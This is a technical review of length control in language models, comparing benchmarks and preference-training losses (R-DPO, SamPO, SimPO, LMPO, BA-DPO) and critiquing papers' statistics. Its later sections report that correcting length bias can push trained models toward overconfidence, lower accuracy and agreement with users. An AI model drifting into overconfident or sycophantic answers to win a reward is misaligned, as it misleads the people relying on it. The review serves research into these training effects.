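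For a target of 200 words, an answer of 180 words scores 61 and one of 220 words scores 82. The formula penalises long answers less than short ones because a reader can delete the excess. Similar formulas apply to maximums and minimums.

| Model | Exact length | Maximum | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 75.4 | 99.5 | 97.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.0 | 96.1 | 95.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 55.4 | 96.8 | 90.1 |
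| DeepSeek V3 | 54.3 | 96.7 | 79.7 |
| GPT-4o | 49.1 | 97.0 | 72.6 |

GPT-4o scored 97.0 for maximum lengths on LIFEBench but broke 39% of the limits in AlpacaEval-LI, which are much tighter. A maximum of 4,096 words does not constrain a model that would have written 400, whereas AlpacaEval-LI's limits are as short as the shortest of three good answers. High scores for maximum lengths on LIFEBench are therefore weak evidence that a model can keep to a limit shorter than what it would otherwise write.

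For exact lengths, the main difficulty seems to be counting. LIFEBench reports that models can't tell accurately how many words they have written, and that reasoning models partly make up for this by checking the length before they answer. In *Prompt-Based One-Shot Exact Length-Controlled Generation with LLMs*, Xie and Lee (2025) get around this by having the model write a number before every word, counting down to zero, and then deleting the numbers. On the MT-Bench-LI questions, with exact targets in place of limits, GPT-4.1 hit the target 9.7% of the time with a plain request. The paper gives two figures for the countdown, 96.3% in one passage and 74.9% in another, and the judged quality fell by almost a full point. When the model wrote a free draft first and then revised it with the countdown, it recovered much of the quality and hit the target 66.9% of the time. The countdown makes the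 model generate far more tokens, so it doesn't help anyone who wants short answers in order to save compute.

Reinforcement learning can build better length control into the model itself. Zhang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *LARFT*, trained four small models on 8,732 prompts with exact targets from 10 to 4,000 words. The reward is 1 for a perfect length and falls in proportion to the relative error, reaching zero when the answer is twice as long as requested. They also saved the model's own answers and trained it to say how many words each contained. These are the results for two of the models:

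| Model and training | LIFEBench, exact length | IFEval | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, original | 53.8 | 80.6 | 83.7 |
| Imitation | 30.1 | 77.1 | 84.9 |
| Reinforcement learning | 70.9 | 79.7 | 84.7 |
| LARFT | 80.6 | 81.5 | 84.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, original | 43.9 | 85.9 | 82.5 |
| Imitation | 42.6 | 76.3 | 84.0 |
| Reinforcement learning | 67.4 | 73.4 | 74.2 |
| LARFT | 77.5 | 81.4 | 74.5 |

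Imitation made length control worse, as it had for the Llama 2 chat model in the LIFT experiments. Zhang and colleagues suggest a similar reason, that a model trained only on good examples has nothing to contrast them with. DPO provides that contrast, but they did not include LIFT-DPO in their comparison, so it is unclear how much of the gain depends on reinforcement learning.

The paper understates the side effects. It reports that the largest drop on general knowledge, mathematics and science tests was about 2 points, but its own results show Llama 3.1 losing 8 points on GSM8K. Qwen2.5 lost nothing on that test. The reward measures only length, so it does nothing to preserve the quality of the answer.

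LIFT and LIFEBench measure length in words, which a reader can check, but the compute needed to generate an answer depends on the number of tokens. *Length Value Model* (2026) therefore restates LIFEBench's targets in tokens and warns that the resulting scores aren't comparable with the original ones.

### How well models of 2026 obey

Recent models follow length limits much better than GPT-4 Turbo did. *Can MLLMs Critique Like Humans?* (2026) tested seven models on writing short aesthetic critiques with a word range in the prompt. GPT-5.5, Kimi K2.6 and Gemma 4 31B stayed within the range every time, while three older models did so in fewer than half of their critiques. Without a range, the models wrote three to seven times as much as the human critics, who averaged 54 words. These results support stating a limit, but they also suggest that leading models no longer need LIFT in particular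 to obey one.

Models still struggle to produce an exact number of words when they have to answer directly. In *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording*, Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models for answers of exactly 5, 8, 10 or 12 words. Claude Opus 4.8 got 82.3% right and GPT-5.5, with reasoning turned off, got 62.7%. When the instruction changed from "Answer using exactly N words" to a request to avoid any other number of words, GPT-5.5 fell to 43.0% and Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 54.7% to 4.7%, though Opus lost only about 3 points. Across nine models, moving the number to the end of a positively worded instruction also lowered average accuracy, from 54.9% to 36.7%.

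Looser targets reduced this sensitivity but did not remove it. For a range of 8 to 12 words, six models averaged 89.4% with the positive wording and 80.6% with the "avoid" wording. LIFT's single template therefore looks like a more serious weakness than it did in 2024. Similarly, a benchmark with one fixed wording, such as AlpacaEval-LI, measures how well a model handles that wording as well as how well it controls length.

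A limit can even make answers longer. Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan (2026), in *Measuring Argument Salience in LLM Responses*, put 28 contested questions, such as whether to abolish capital punishment, to eight models with various word limits. These are the average lengths for five of them:

| Model | Limit of 50 words | Limit of 200 | Limit of 1,000 | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 49 | 190 | 881 | 422 |
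| Kimi K3 | 48 | 190 | 732 | 441 |
| GLM-5.2 | 44 | 168 | 587 | 382 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 42 | 146 | 612 | 393 |
| Grok 4 | 36 | 107 | 280 | 181 |

Every model's average was below every limit, but with an average of 49 words under a limit of 50, many individual answers could have exceeded the limit. With a limit of 1,000 words, all eight models wrote 1.4 to 2.1 times as much as they did with no limit. A stated maximum seems to act partly as a suggested length, so a developer who adds a generous limit to a system prompt may get longer answers. A limit shortens answers only if it is below the length the model would write without one.

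## How much quality each method keeps as answers get shorter

Scores from different papers can't be combined into a single ranking. Before any further training, Llama 3 8B Instruct had an LC win rate of 22.9% in Lu and colleagues' SamPO experiments, 26.0% in Meng and colleagues' SimPO experiments and 38.3% in the LD-DPO experiments of Liu and colleagues, who attribute such differences to the choice of judge. That spread is larger than nearly every difference between methods. The useful figures are therefore how much shorter a method's answers are than those of the same study's DPO model, and how much better or worse they score.

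The raw and length-controlled (LC) win rates are more informative together. If the raw win rate doesn't fall as answers get shorter, quality has very probably not fallen either. If the raw win rate falls while the LC win rate rises, the conclusion about quality depends on how much one trusts the length correction.

Small differences in win rate mean little. *Uniform Information Density-Based Preference Optimization* (2026) gives standard errors of 1.5 to 1.75 points for win rates on AlpacaEval 2. If two models' errors were independent, the difference between their win rates would have a standard error of more than 2 points. The actual standard error is probably somewhat lower because both models answer the same prompts, but neither figure includes the variation between training runs of the same model.

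### R-DPO and SamPO side by side

Lu and colleagues trained DPO, R-DPO and SamPO on UltraFeedback with beta at 0.1 and almost all other settings the same. They call R-DPO "Length-normed DPO", which is confusing because R-DPO doesn't divide anything by length. They ran R-DPO with a single alpha, 0.01.

| Model and training | Tokens | LC win rate (%) | Raw win rate (%) | Length against DPO | LC against DPO (points) |
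|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu2-13B, no preference training | 262 | 10.0 | 5.1 | −30% | −5.0 |
| Tulu2-13B, DPO | 372 | 15.0 | 10.7 | | |
| Tulu2-13B, R-DPO | 250 | 13.4 | 7.5 | −33% | −1.6 |
| Tulu2-13B, SamPO | 339 | 17.6 | 11.8 | −9% | +2.6 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct, no further training | 421 | 22.9 | 22.6 | 0% | −0.3 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct, DPO | 422 | 23.2 | 23.3 | | |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct, R-DPO | 377 | 27.4 | 24.0 | −11% | +4.2 |
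| Llama 3 8B Instruct, SamPO | 375 | 32.0 | 29.0 | −11% | +8.8 |

DPO made Tulu2's answers 110 tokens longer. R-DPO removed all of that growth and kept about two thirds of DPO's gain in LC win rate, but less than half of its gain in raw win rate. SamPO scored higher than DPO on both measures, but it removed only 33 of the 110 tokens, leaving its answers 89 tokens longer than R-DPO's. A weaker length penalty might have raised R-DPO's score while lengthening its answers to SamPO's 339 tokens, so the Tulu2 results don't show which method loses less quality at a given length.

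The Llama 3 results are more informative because the two methods' answers differed in length by only two tokens on average, so a judge's preference for length can't favour either one. SamPO won by about 5 points on both measures, which is the best direct evidence that it keeps more quality than R-DPO. But this evidence comes from one training run per method, by SamPO's designers, who did not tune R-DPO's alpha.

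They also trained the small Pythia 2.8B model on Anthropic's dialogues and the Reddit summaries. Here the win rate is a raw one against the fine-tuned model from which training started:

| Training | Dialogues, tokens | Dialogues, win rate (%) | Summaries, tokens | Summaries, win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 250 | 74.5 | 54 | 61.0 |
| R-DPO | 246 | 69.0 | 47 | 58.1 |
| SamPO | 113 | 82.8 | 70 | 65.7 |
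| DPO plus imitation of chosen answers | 41 | 86.1 | 41 | 45.7 |
| SimPO | 15 | 78.9 | 32 | 33.3 |

On the dialogues, SamPO cut the length by more than half and won more often. R-DPO seems to have had almost no effect, although Park and colleagues found that the same alpha greatly shortened the same model's answers. This may be partly because Lu and colleagues stopped generation at 256 tokens. Averages of 250 and 246 mean that most answers reached that limit, so the real difference in length is unknown. R-DPO's average also matches another method's in the paper to two decimal places, which could be a copying error.

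The results for summaries show the opposite. SamPO's summaries were 29% longer than DPO's, so the judge's bias toward longer answers may account for some or all of SamPO's 4.7-point lead. R-DPO's summaries were 12% shorter than DPO's and their win rate was 2.9 points lower, a difference that could easily be due to chance with only 256 prompts.

The dialogue results also show that a raw win rate can be a poor measure of usefulness, since a judge can apparently favour answers that are too short as well as too long. SimPO's replies averaged 15 tokens and still won 79% of the time. In one example, the preferred answer in the dataset promises to give the user some links, while SimPO's model just replied "Sure!" Lu and colleagues suspect that GPT-4 accepts such replies because it has to pick one of two answers.

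### A different order in the LD-DPO experiments

Liu and colleagues compared the same methods on six models: Llama 2 13B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B, each in a base version that they fine-tuned themselves and in the developer's chat version. They trained on UltraFeedback for one pass, where Lu and colleagues had used three. These are the average changes relative to DPO over the six models:

| Method | Length on AlpacaEval 2 | LC win rate (points) | MT-Bench (out of 10) | Models with a higher LC win rate than DPO |
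|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-DPO | −20% | +0.7 | −0.15 | 4 of 6 |
| SamPO | −7% | +1.2 | −0.06 | 6 of 6 |
| SimPO | −8% | −0.1 | −0.10 | 3 of 6 |
| LD-DPO | −22% | +3.6 | +0.15 | 6 of 6 |

R-DPO shortened answers by a fifth with almost no loss in LC win rate, while SamPO shortened them only slightly and gained slightly more. On Llama 3 8B Instruct, where SamPO had beaten R-DPO by nearly 5 points in the other study, the two scored almost the same (40.8% for SamPO, 41.1% for R-DPO), and R-DPO's answers were 50 tokens shorter. Both studies used the same starting model and preference dataset, but they differed in the number of training passes and the judge. Liu and colleagues also set R-DPO's alpha at 0.05, five times the value in the other study.

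R-DPO did better on the chat models than on the base models. It raised the LC win rate of all three chat models, by 1.6 points on average, with answers 5% to 19% shorter than DPO's. On the base models it shortened answers by 18% to 34%, and the LC win rate fell by 0.3 points on average. MT-Bench scores fell for all three base models, most on Qwen2, from 6.73 to 6.16. The penalty was probably too strong for the base models, because their answers were already short after DPO, at around 200 to 270 tokens, and R-DPO made them shorter than before preference training.

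LD-DPO scored highest on every model, but Liu and colleagues tried ten values for its discount and reported the best one for each model. In Lu and colleagues' experiments, three SamPO runs with different random seeds had a standard deviation of about 0.6 points. With the same variation, the best of ten LD-DPO runs would score about 0.9 points above their average by chance, even if the discount made no difference. That is too little to explain a lead of 3.6 points, but it does exaggerate the lead over R-DPO and SamPO. R-DPO might also have improved if Liu and colleagues had tuned its alpha for each model.

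### R-DPO and LIFT-DPO on prompts that state no limit

*Following Length Constraints in Instructions* also reports results on the ordinary versions of AlpacaEval 2 and MT-Bench, without added word limits. The last column of this table is the average for MT-Bench's mathematics, coding and reasoning questions:

| Model and training | Words on AlpacaEval 2 | LC win rate (%) | Raw win rate (%) | MT-Bench | Mathematics, coding, reasoning |
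|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B Base, DPO | 211 | 13.1 | 8.6 | 7.45 | 5.30 |
| Llama 2 70B Base, R-DPO, alpha 0.01 | 204 | 11.3 | 7.5 | 6.65 | 4.17 |
| Llama 2 70B Base, R-DPO, alpha 0.1 | 187 | 13.6 | 8.0 | 6.53 | 3.53 |
| Llama 2 70B Base, LIFT-DPO | 220 | 15.4 | 9.9 | 7.54 | 4.77 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat, DPO | 218 | 23.3 | 12.6 | 7.58 | 5.03 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat, LIFT-DPO | 242 | 20.5 | 12.9 | 7.45 | 4.70 |
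| Llama 3 8B Base, DPO | 188 | 13.9 | 7.8 | 7.11 | 4.90 |
| Llama 3 8B Base, LIFT-DPO | 158 | 15.7 | 7.2 | 6.99 | 4.40 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct, DPO | 308 | 26.3 | 25.8 | 8.38 | 6.30 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct, LIFT-DPO | 285 | 26.5 | 22.7 | 8.32 | 6.27 |

For the Llama 3 base model, the paper mistakenly swaps the mathematics scores with those for writing and the humanities. MT-Bench has three categories in the mathematics group and five in the writing and humanities group, and the scores average out to the overall 7.11 and 6.99 only if the two columns are switched back.

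With alpha at 0.1, R-DPO made answers 11% shorter and left the LC win rate on AlpacaEval 2 about the same. But the MT-Bench score fell by almost one point, and the score for mathematics, coding and reasoning fell from 5.30 to 3.53. A method can therefore keep its LC win rate on general chat prompts and still do much worse on questions that require reasoning.

The run with alpha at 0.01 makes it doubtful that shorter answers caused the drop in scores. Its answers on AlpacaEval 2 were only 3% shorter than DPO's, yet its MT-Bench score had already dropped to 6.65. The penalty may have done harm in another way, such as by taking weight away from useful pairs, or these runs may have turned out worse for unrelated reasons. The mathematics, coding and reasoning score is also based on only 30 questions. If scores on single questions have a standard deviation of about 3 points, chance could easily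 produce a difference of up to 1.5 points between two models. The drop of 1.1 would be within that range, and the drop of 1.8 just outside it.

LIFT-DPO made answers longer for both Llama 2 models and shorter for both Llama 3 models. Its LC win rate was higher than DPO's for three of the four models and 2.8 points lower for Llama 2 70B Chat. The raw win rate rose where answers got longer and fell where they got shorter. The largest fall was 3.1 points, for Llama 3 8B Instruct, whose answers became 7% shorter.

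The paper concludes that LIFT-DPO causes no loss of performance on ordinary prompts. That is roughly right, but its text cites whichever win rate looks better. For the Llama 2 models, it gives the raw win rate, which rose, and omits the LC win rate, which fell for the Chat model. For the Llama 3 models, whose raw win rates fell, it cites the LC win rates. LIFT-DPO's mathematics, coding and reasoning score was also lower than DPO's for all four models, but only by 0.03 to 0.53 points. LIFT-DPO may cause a small loss in that area, but these tests are too small to tell.

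### Length-normalised losses as a yardstick

The methods so far start from DPO's sum over tokens and correct it. SimPO gives up the sum altogether and uses beta times the average log-probability, without a reference model. It is a useful yardstick because many researchers have run it and because it removes the sum's dependence on length completely. Meng and colleagues compared it with DPO and R-DPO on four models:

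| Starting model | LC: DPO (%) | LC: R-DPO (%) | LC: SimPO (%) | Raw: DPO (%) | Raw: R-DPO (%) | Raw: SimPO (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B Base | 15.1 | 17.4 | 21.5 | 12.5 | 12.8 | 20.8 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 26.8 | 27.3 | 32.1 | 24.9 | 24.5 | 34.8 |
| Llama 3 8B Base | 18.2 | 17.6 | 22.0 | 15.5 | 14.4 | 20.3 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 40.3 | 41.1 | 44.7 | 37.9 | 37.8 | 40.5 |

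R-DPO again scored about the same as DPO, with an average gain of less than a point in LC win rate. Its claimed benefit is shorter answers of similar quality. SimPO gained between 3.8 and 6.4 points with answers about as long as DPO's. On Llama 3 8B Instruct, its answers averaged 1,825 characters, compared with 1,837 for DPO.

SimPO depends heavily on length normalisation. When Meng and colleagues replaced the average log-probability with a sum, the LC win rate fell from 21.5% to 11.9% on Mistral 7B Base and from 32.1% to 19.1% on Mistral 7B Instruct, and the models wrote long, repetitive text. Both results are below DPO's, even though DPO also uses a sum. A long answer has a low total log-probability under any model, so a loss that uses the plain sum has to raise a long winner's log-probability a lot before it exceeds a short loser's. DPO cancels most of this effect by subtracting the reference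 model's log-probability, which is low for the same reason.

Meng and colleagues measured the remaining length bias by correlating average log-probability with answer length on held-out text. The rank correlation was 0.82 for SimPO without normalisation, 0.59 for DPO and 0.34 for SimPO. These correlations describe how the models score text, but they predict the length of the models' own answers poorly. DPO's answers were about as long as SimPO's or slightly shorter, despite DPO's higher correlation.

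Li, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Length-Controlled Margin-Based Preference Optimization without Reference Model*, added explicit length control to a loss of this kind. Their method, LMPO, subtracts a margin from the difference between the two average log-probabilities, so that the chosen answer has to win by more. The margin is

$$m = (1 - p_w)\big(1 - (p_w - p_l)^5\big),$$

where $p_w$ and $p_l$ are the average token probabilities of the chosen and the rejected answer after an adjustment for length. The adjustment multiplies each answer's average log-probability by the mean length of the pair and divides it by the answer's own length. LMPO then standardises $m$ and multiplies it by a setting called lambda.

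Suppose the two answers have 300 and 150 tokens, and both have an average log-probability of −0.5. The adjustment factors are 0.75 and 1.5, so $p$ is 0.69 for the long answer and 0.47 for the short one. This makes $m$ 0.31 if the long answer is chosen and 0.53 if the short one is. Under LMPO, a short chosen answer must therefore beat the rejected one by a larger margin, and it gets more weight in training. R-DPO shifts the weights in the same direction.

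Li and colleagues took their DPO figures from the SimPO paper. For SimPO, they tested the published Llama 3 models and trained the Mistral models again themselves. These are the changes relative to DPO:

| Starting model | SimPO, length | SimPO, LC (points) | SimPO, raw (points) | LMPO, length | LMPO, LC (points) | LMPO, raw (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B Base | +22% | +2.6 | +4.0 | −9% | +5.8 | +2.4 |
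| Mistral 7B Instruct | +30% | +2.9 | +6.8 | +4% | +3.0 | +3.1 |
| Llama 3 8B Base | +15% | +3.4 | +4.5 | +1% | +3.1 | +2.2 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | −5% | +3.6 | +1.1 | −5% | +3.4 | +1.1 |

On three of the four models, SimPO and LMPO had nearly the same length-controlled (LC) win rate. SimPO had a higher raw win rate than LMPO only where its answers were longer. LMPO's answers were no more than 4% longer than DPO's and had higher raw and LC win rates, so its improvement over DPO doesn't depend on the length correction.

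A test on Mistral 7B Base varied lambda to compare one method at several answer lengths, which most of these studies don't do. As lambda rose from 0.05 to 1.0, the average answer shrank from 1,751 characters to 1,351. The raw win rate hardly changed (14.6% and 14.9%), and the LC win rate rose from 16.1% to 20.9%. Because the judge favours long answers, a steady raw win rate with 23% less text is good evidence that the missing text was padding.

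LMPO is less convincing on Arena-Hard. Its win rate on Llama 3 8B Base was 30.1%, compared with 26.9% for SimPO, but its answers averaged 1,114 tokens, about twice the length of DPO's. Li and colleagues attribute this length to a tokenizer fault that sometimes adds a second start marker. An extra marker would add only one token, so the fault could explain the length only if it also changed what the model wrote. Arena-Hard's win rate has no length correction, and Meng and colleagues suspect that the benchmark favours long answers.

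Another variant keeps the normalisation and changes the shape of the reward. Gupta, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaPO*, use

$$r(x,y) = \beta\,\frac{1 - \bar p^{\,-\alpha}}{\alpha},$$

where $\bar p$ is the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities and alpha sets the curvature, so it has nothing to do with R-DPO's penalty. As alpha approaches zero, the formula becomes $\beta \log \bar p$, which is SimPO's reward. On the chat versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, they report AlpacaEval 2 results 7% to 10% better than SimPO's and 15% to 50% better than DPO's. These are relative improvements, so a gain of 10% on a win rate of 40% is 4 points. Earlier work had tried the same family of curves without dividing by length and found no benefit, which Gupta and colleagues take as a sign that the normalisation is essential.

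### The same method in different hands

SimPO's results also show how much a method's score depends on who runs it. This table gives its LC win rate minus that of DPO in the same study:

| Study | Method the study proposes | SimPO minus DPO (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Meng and colleagues | SimPO | +3.8 to +6.4 on four models |
| Li and colleagues | LMPO | +2.6 to +3.6 on four models |
| Lu and colleagues | SamPO | −7.2 on Tulu2-13B, +8.1 on Llama 3 8B Instruct |
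| Liu and colleagues | LD-DPO | −2.6 to +1.9 on six models |

SimPO comes first in its own paper, but in Lu and colleagues' Tulu2 experiment its LC win rate was 7.8%, worse than with no preference training. This can happen without bad faith, because researchers know their own method best and tend to give it the most attention. Li and colleagues say they tuned SimPO, but their Mistral versions scored 3.8 and 2.4 points below those of Meng and colleagues. A gap of 2 to 4 points is as large as most of the differences in this section, and in every comparison here, R-DPO was run by researchers who did not develop it.

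The training data can matter more than the loss. Lu and colleagues tested the SimPO version of Llama 3 8B Instruct that Meng and colleagues had released, and it had an LC win rate of 43.4% with answers of 387 tokens. Lu and colleagues' own SimPO run reached 31.3% with 375 tokens. The main known difference is that they trained on ordinary UltraFeedback pairs, while the released model was trained on pairs of its own sampled answers. Similarly, DPO raised Llama 3 8B Instruct's LC win rate by 14 points with the model's own answers, but by only 0.3 and 1.9 points in the two studies that used ready-made pairs. A team that wants short, good answers might therefore gain more from sampling new pairs than from changing the loss. However, the released model had a lower average on Lu and colleagues' five other benchmarks (60.5 against 64.1).

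Few comparisons come from people with no method of their own to promote. In the largest recent one, *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, Li (2026) trained a 1.5B model five times with each of 20 versions of DPO and tested the results on GSM8K. No version was significantly better than ordinary DPO, and SimPO was 11.5 points worse. With a 7B model, however, SimPO scored highest, at 85.8% against 83.9% for DPO.

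This study has limited relevance to length because it didn't measure answer length or test SamPO or LIFT-DPO. It tested a version labelled RDPO, but the paper describes that as a "robust divergence penalty", so it is probably a different method from R-DPO. The test was also too small to detect modest gains. The best version scored 4.1 points higher than DPO, but the difference wasn't statistically significant after correction for the number of versions tested.

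SimPO may have done poorly at 1.5B because Li set beta to 0.1, while SimPO's designers recommend 2.0 to 2.5. Beta multiplies the gap between the two answers' average log-probabilities, which is already small, so a beta of 0.1 leaves almost nothing. With Li's margin of 0.5, a pair starts with a weight of $\sigma(0.5)$, or 0.62. Once the gap has grown to 1, which is a big change, the weight is still 0.60, whereas at a beta of 2.5 it would have fallen to 0.12. With the low setting, training therefore continues at nearly full strength on pairs the model has already learned. Lu and colleagues also found that SimPO collapsed with beta at 0.1 and three passes through the data.

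Yamamoto and Kawahara tested their own method alongside older ones in which they had no stake, including SamPO and IPO. IPO replaces DPO's loss with a squared one, and their version used length-normalised log-probabilities. Its accuracy peaked at 55.7% and then fell to 46.0%, a far larger drop than ordinary DPO's, so dividing by length does not guarantee stable training.

None of these comparisons includes length-balanced pairs. The Olmo 3 team tested its filter against its own unfiltered data, and nobody seems to have tested such a filter against R-DPO or SamPO on the same model.

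### Moving the score by asking for a different length

Most of these comparisons rely on the LC win rate, which can also change when only the word limit in the prompt changes. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* tested the LIFT-DPO version of Llama 3 8B Instruct under tighter and looser word limits, and its LC win rate on AlpacaEval 2 ranged from 23% to 29%. That 6-point range is larger than both SamPO's lead over R-DPO in the SamPO paper and LD-DPO's average lead over DPO.

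The researchers take this as a sign that people can still manipulate the LC win rate. They are right in that a developer could pick the most favourable length before submitting a model. But this doesn't show that the correction is broken, because an answer cut to a few words is often worse, and a good measure should score it lower.

The correction also raises win rates more when answers are shorter. GPT-4 Turbo, the opponent, writes about 500 tokens. On Tulu2-13B, the correction raised DPO's win rate from 10.7% to 15.0%, at 372 tokens, and R-DPO's from 7.5% to 13.4%, at 250 tokens. Nearly half of R-DPO's corrected score is therefore an estimate of how the judge would have voted if its answers had been twice as long. If that estimate is too high, R-DPO lost more quality than the 1.6 points in the table. The raw win rate fell by 3.2 points, but that overstates the loss because the judge favours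 DPO's longer answers. The real loss is probably between the two figures.

A better comparison would be to train each method at several strengths, plot quality against length, and compare the methods at equal answer lengths. Park and colleagues came close to this when they matched penalised models with equally brief ones trained at a higher beta. The plot should also include an ordinary DPO model prompted to be brief, because this needs no extra training. A length correction is worth using only if it gives better answers than that model does at the same length.

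## What else changes when only length is corrected

Two models can write equally long answers and still differ in other ways that sway judges. One may use more bullet points, sound more certain or agree with the user more often. A length correction stops a model from scoring well just by writing more, but *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) argues that training may then push the model towards these other features.

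### Why one correction can move other features

The features that judges reward tend to occur together. Models often write more when they are unsure, for example, so long answers tend to contain more hedging. In the simplest version of Lamparth and colleagues' theory, all features follow a joint normal distribution and have a standard deviation of 1. Taking length out of the reward then shifts the average of another feature by

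$$-\frac{\rho\,a}{\beta},$$

where $a$ is how much the reward favoured length and $\rho$ is the correlation between length and the other feature in the reference model's answers. If $a$ and beta are both 0.1 and the correlation between length and confidence is −0.3, the model's answers become more confident by 0.3 standard deviations. Accuracy falls in the same way if longer answers are more accurate.

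"Substitution" can be a misleading name, because the formula also allows the second bias to shrink when length is corrected. If long answers contain more Markdown (headings, bold text and lists), the correlation is positive, and correcting length reduces Markdown too. Lamparth and colleagues count any change in an unwanted feature as redirection, even a decrease, and the second bias gets smaller in their own numerical examples of substitution.

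They also prove that a fixed set of test answers can't reveal the problem. The same correction can help with one reference model and do harm with another while every score on the test set stays the same, even if the test includes the true quality of each answer. The outcome depends on correlations in the model's own answers. AlpacaEval does use those answers, but its win rates don't show which other features have changed.

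### A length penalty that made answers less accurate

In the main experiment, Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 3B Instruct on UltraFeedback prompts using GRPO, a reinforcement learning method. They subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points from the reward for every 100 tokens, with four runs at each setting. They then tested the trained models on general-knowledge questions from TriviaQA, which required an answer and the probability that it was right.

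| Measure | Starting model | No penalty | Penalty of 4 | Penalty of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| MMLU accuracy (multiple choice) | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| Right answers that became wrong when the user objected | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.60 |

Between no penalty and the strongest one, accuracy fell by 15 points and confidence rose by 4. Lamparth and colleagues describe this as a shift from length to overconfidence, but about four fifths of the growth in the gap between confidence and accuracy came from the model getting more questions wrong. This is a serious side effect, and MMLU didn't detect it.

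The cause is less clear. The researchers did not test whether the reward model had pushed confidence up or whether the penalised models refused more questions. The result is also imprecise, with a 95% interval of 0.29 to 0.52 for accuracy at the strongest penalty.

A length penalty plausibly adds to the pressure against hedging, because hedging uses extra tokens and also lowers the reward score. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of correct answers. Five reward models then became worse at picking the correct answer, and their accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%.

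The strength of the penalty seems to matter a lot. The milder penalty kept answers at about the starting model's length, and its effects on confidence and accuracy were within the margin of error. Lamparth and colleagues think four runs were too few to detect a small effect. The clear harm appeared only when the penalty made answers much shorter than the starting model's.

Agreement with the user was another likely substitute for length. The researchers analysed 14,375 answers from eight models to Reddit posts in which other users had judged the poster to be in the wrong. Answers that endorsed the poster's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter, perhaps because disagreement needs more explanation. A length penalty could therefore favour agreement, but in the GRPO runs the model did not give in to the user significantly more or less often.

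### Corrections to the reward model

Lamparth and colleagues also tested two ways of removing length bias from a reward model. They used a small Llama model to generate 64 answers to each prompt, and used each of five reward models to select the best one. They did not train the language model further for this test.

One correction fits a curve of reward against length and subtracts it from the reward. With all AlpacaEval prompts pooled, this cut the average strength of the correlation between length and reward from 0.32 to 0.04. But rewards are used to choose between answers to the same prompt, and within prompts the average correlation strength rose slightly, from 0.10 to 0.12. With one reward model, the accuracy of the chosen answers on GSM8K fell from 71.5% to 67.9% after the correction.

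The other correction, from Fein and colleagues, removes the direction in the reward model's internal activations that separates long answers from short ones. On AlpacaEval, it weakened the link between length and reward within prompts for all five reward models and improved the length-controlled (LC) win rate for four of them.

A correction can look successful on average but fail in the comparisons that matter, much as equal average lengths can hide a bias in training pairs. The researchers measured only length, so the test can't show whether another feature replaced it.

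### Whether the result carries over to DPO

Lamparth and colleagues ran no DPO experiment. They correctly argue that R-DPO's ideal solution is the same as that of reinforcement learning with a fixed penalty per token, but real DPO training does not reach that solution. GRPO keeps scoring new answers, so it can find whatever the reward model overrates, while DPO on a fixed dataset can learn only from differences between the answers in it. Iterative DPO is closer to GRPO and probably more prone to learning what the reward model overrates.

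Lamparth and colleagues also reread Park and colleagues' results. On the Reddit summaries with beta at 0.05, the win rate fell from about 56% to about 45% with the weaker penalty and 44% with the stronger one. Park and colleagues called their changes in win rate insignificant, but Lamparth and colleagues estimate that this one was significant. With 256 prompts, a drop of 11 points is about 2.5 standard errors. However, this is the worst result from several settings, and GPT-4's preference for longer summaries could explain part of it. The drop also doesn't show that another feature took the place of length. Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published bias corrections and found none that reported enough to rule out this kind of substitution.

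The only direct evidence from DPO comes from *BA-DPO*, which used MultiPref, a dataset of votes by 227 people. R-DPO with alpha = 0.02 raised the share of answers containing Markdown to 70%, compared with 62% for ordinary DPO. But this was a single run in which the average answer fell to 138 tokens, less than half the starting model's length, and a reward model scored the answers below the starting model's. The Markdown figure is also adjusted to the starting model's mix of lengths, so it may depend heavily on the few answers that were still long.

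With alpha at 0.005, the Markdown rate on a 0.5B model was 63.4%, compared with 61.8% for ordinary DPO. On an 8B model it was 56.8%, compared with 56.7%. Both differences are within the margin of error.

### How BA-DPO estimates a bias

Bias-adjusted DPO (BA-DPO) corrects for any feature that a program can detect in an answer. Let $g(y)$ be 1 if the answer has the feature and 0 if it doesn't. The loss is

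$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{BA-DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\Delta + \theta\,(g(y_w) - g(y_l))\big)\Big],$$

where theta ($\theta$) is the annotators' bias towards the feature. R-DPO is the special case in which $g$ is the number of tokens and someone fixes theta in advance. BA-DPO learns theta during training. If answers with the feature win more often than the loss currently predicts, theta rises and, like R-DPO's length term, accounts for more of those wins.

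With theta at 0.8, a pair starts with a weight of 0.31 if only the winner has the feature, 0.69 if only the loser has it, and the usual 0.5 if the answers don't differ on it. BA-DPO therefore changes the weights of pairs, unlike Style-Debiased DPO, which reverses many preferences.

Theta has to learn quickly, or the model will learn the bias first, so BA-DPO uses a much higher learning rate for theta than for the model. In one test, BA-DPO removed 93% of a bias, but only 72% when the model's learning rate was four times as high.

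When there are several features, the loss has a separate theta for each one. If the dataset records who cast each vote, BA-DPO can also estimate how each annotator differs from the average. These estimates predicted individual votes well but hardly changed the trained model, which is not given the annotators' identities.

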